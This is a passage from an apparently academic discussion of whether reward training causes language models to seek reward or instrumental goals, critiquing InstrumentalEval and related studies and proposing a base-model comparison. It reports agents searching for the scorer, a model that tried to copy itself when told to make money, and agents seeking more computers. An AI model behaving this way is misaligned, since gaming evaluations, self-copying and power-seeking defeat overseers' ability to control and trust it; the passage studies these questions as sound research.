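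These findings are consistent with the incentive created by reward, but they come from models that had been through every stage of training. So an agent may look for the scorer because doing so earned reward in the past, or because its training text described tests and it infers that passing this one is the task. The reports do not establish that any of these models meets Turner's criterion for a reward optimiser, which is a consistent preference for the reward signal over completing the task.

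### The search for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests language models for instrumental convergence. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of test situations, and uses it to compare models trained by reinforcement learning directly on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on reward from human ratings. The researchers expected the models trained on outcomes to pursue instrumental goals more often. In one reported case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

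The design can't isolate the effect of reward, because both groups had trained on it. The groups differed in where the reward came from and probably in how many steps it covered, but also in ability, developer and training data. A model that reasons at length may also mention self-copying more often because it considers more options. And if the situation reads like a story about a dangerous AI, a predictor would write a response in which the model copies itself.

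In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, the ordinary model chose the harmful option less often after post-training that included preference optimisation, although by then it also had an instruction to be harmless. A reward can discourage power-seeking as well as encourage it, and the people who chose the preferred answers here presumably disliked it.

A more informative test would run a base model as an agent, with the same tools, tasks and instructions as a reward-trained model of equal ability. None of these studies does so. The test would be difficult because a base model tends to drift out of its role, and may write the user's next message or invent the result of a command instead of waiting for it. Much of the skill needed to act over many steps also comes from the reward training that the test would leave out. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether a reward-trained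 agent that seeks access to more computers does so because of its objective, because it is capable enough to see their use, or because its developers gave it tools and a task that made this possible.

One way around the problem would be to train a copy of the base model with log loss on a fixed set of successful runs until it succeeded as often as the reward-trained agent, then compare how the two behave on new tasks. The runs would have to come from people. If they came from the reward-trained agent, the copy would learn the agent's habits along with its skills, so similar rates of power-seeking in the two models would not be evidence about the objective's effect.
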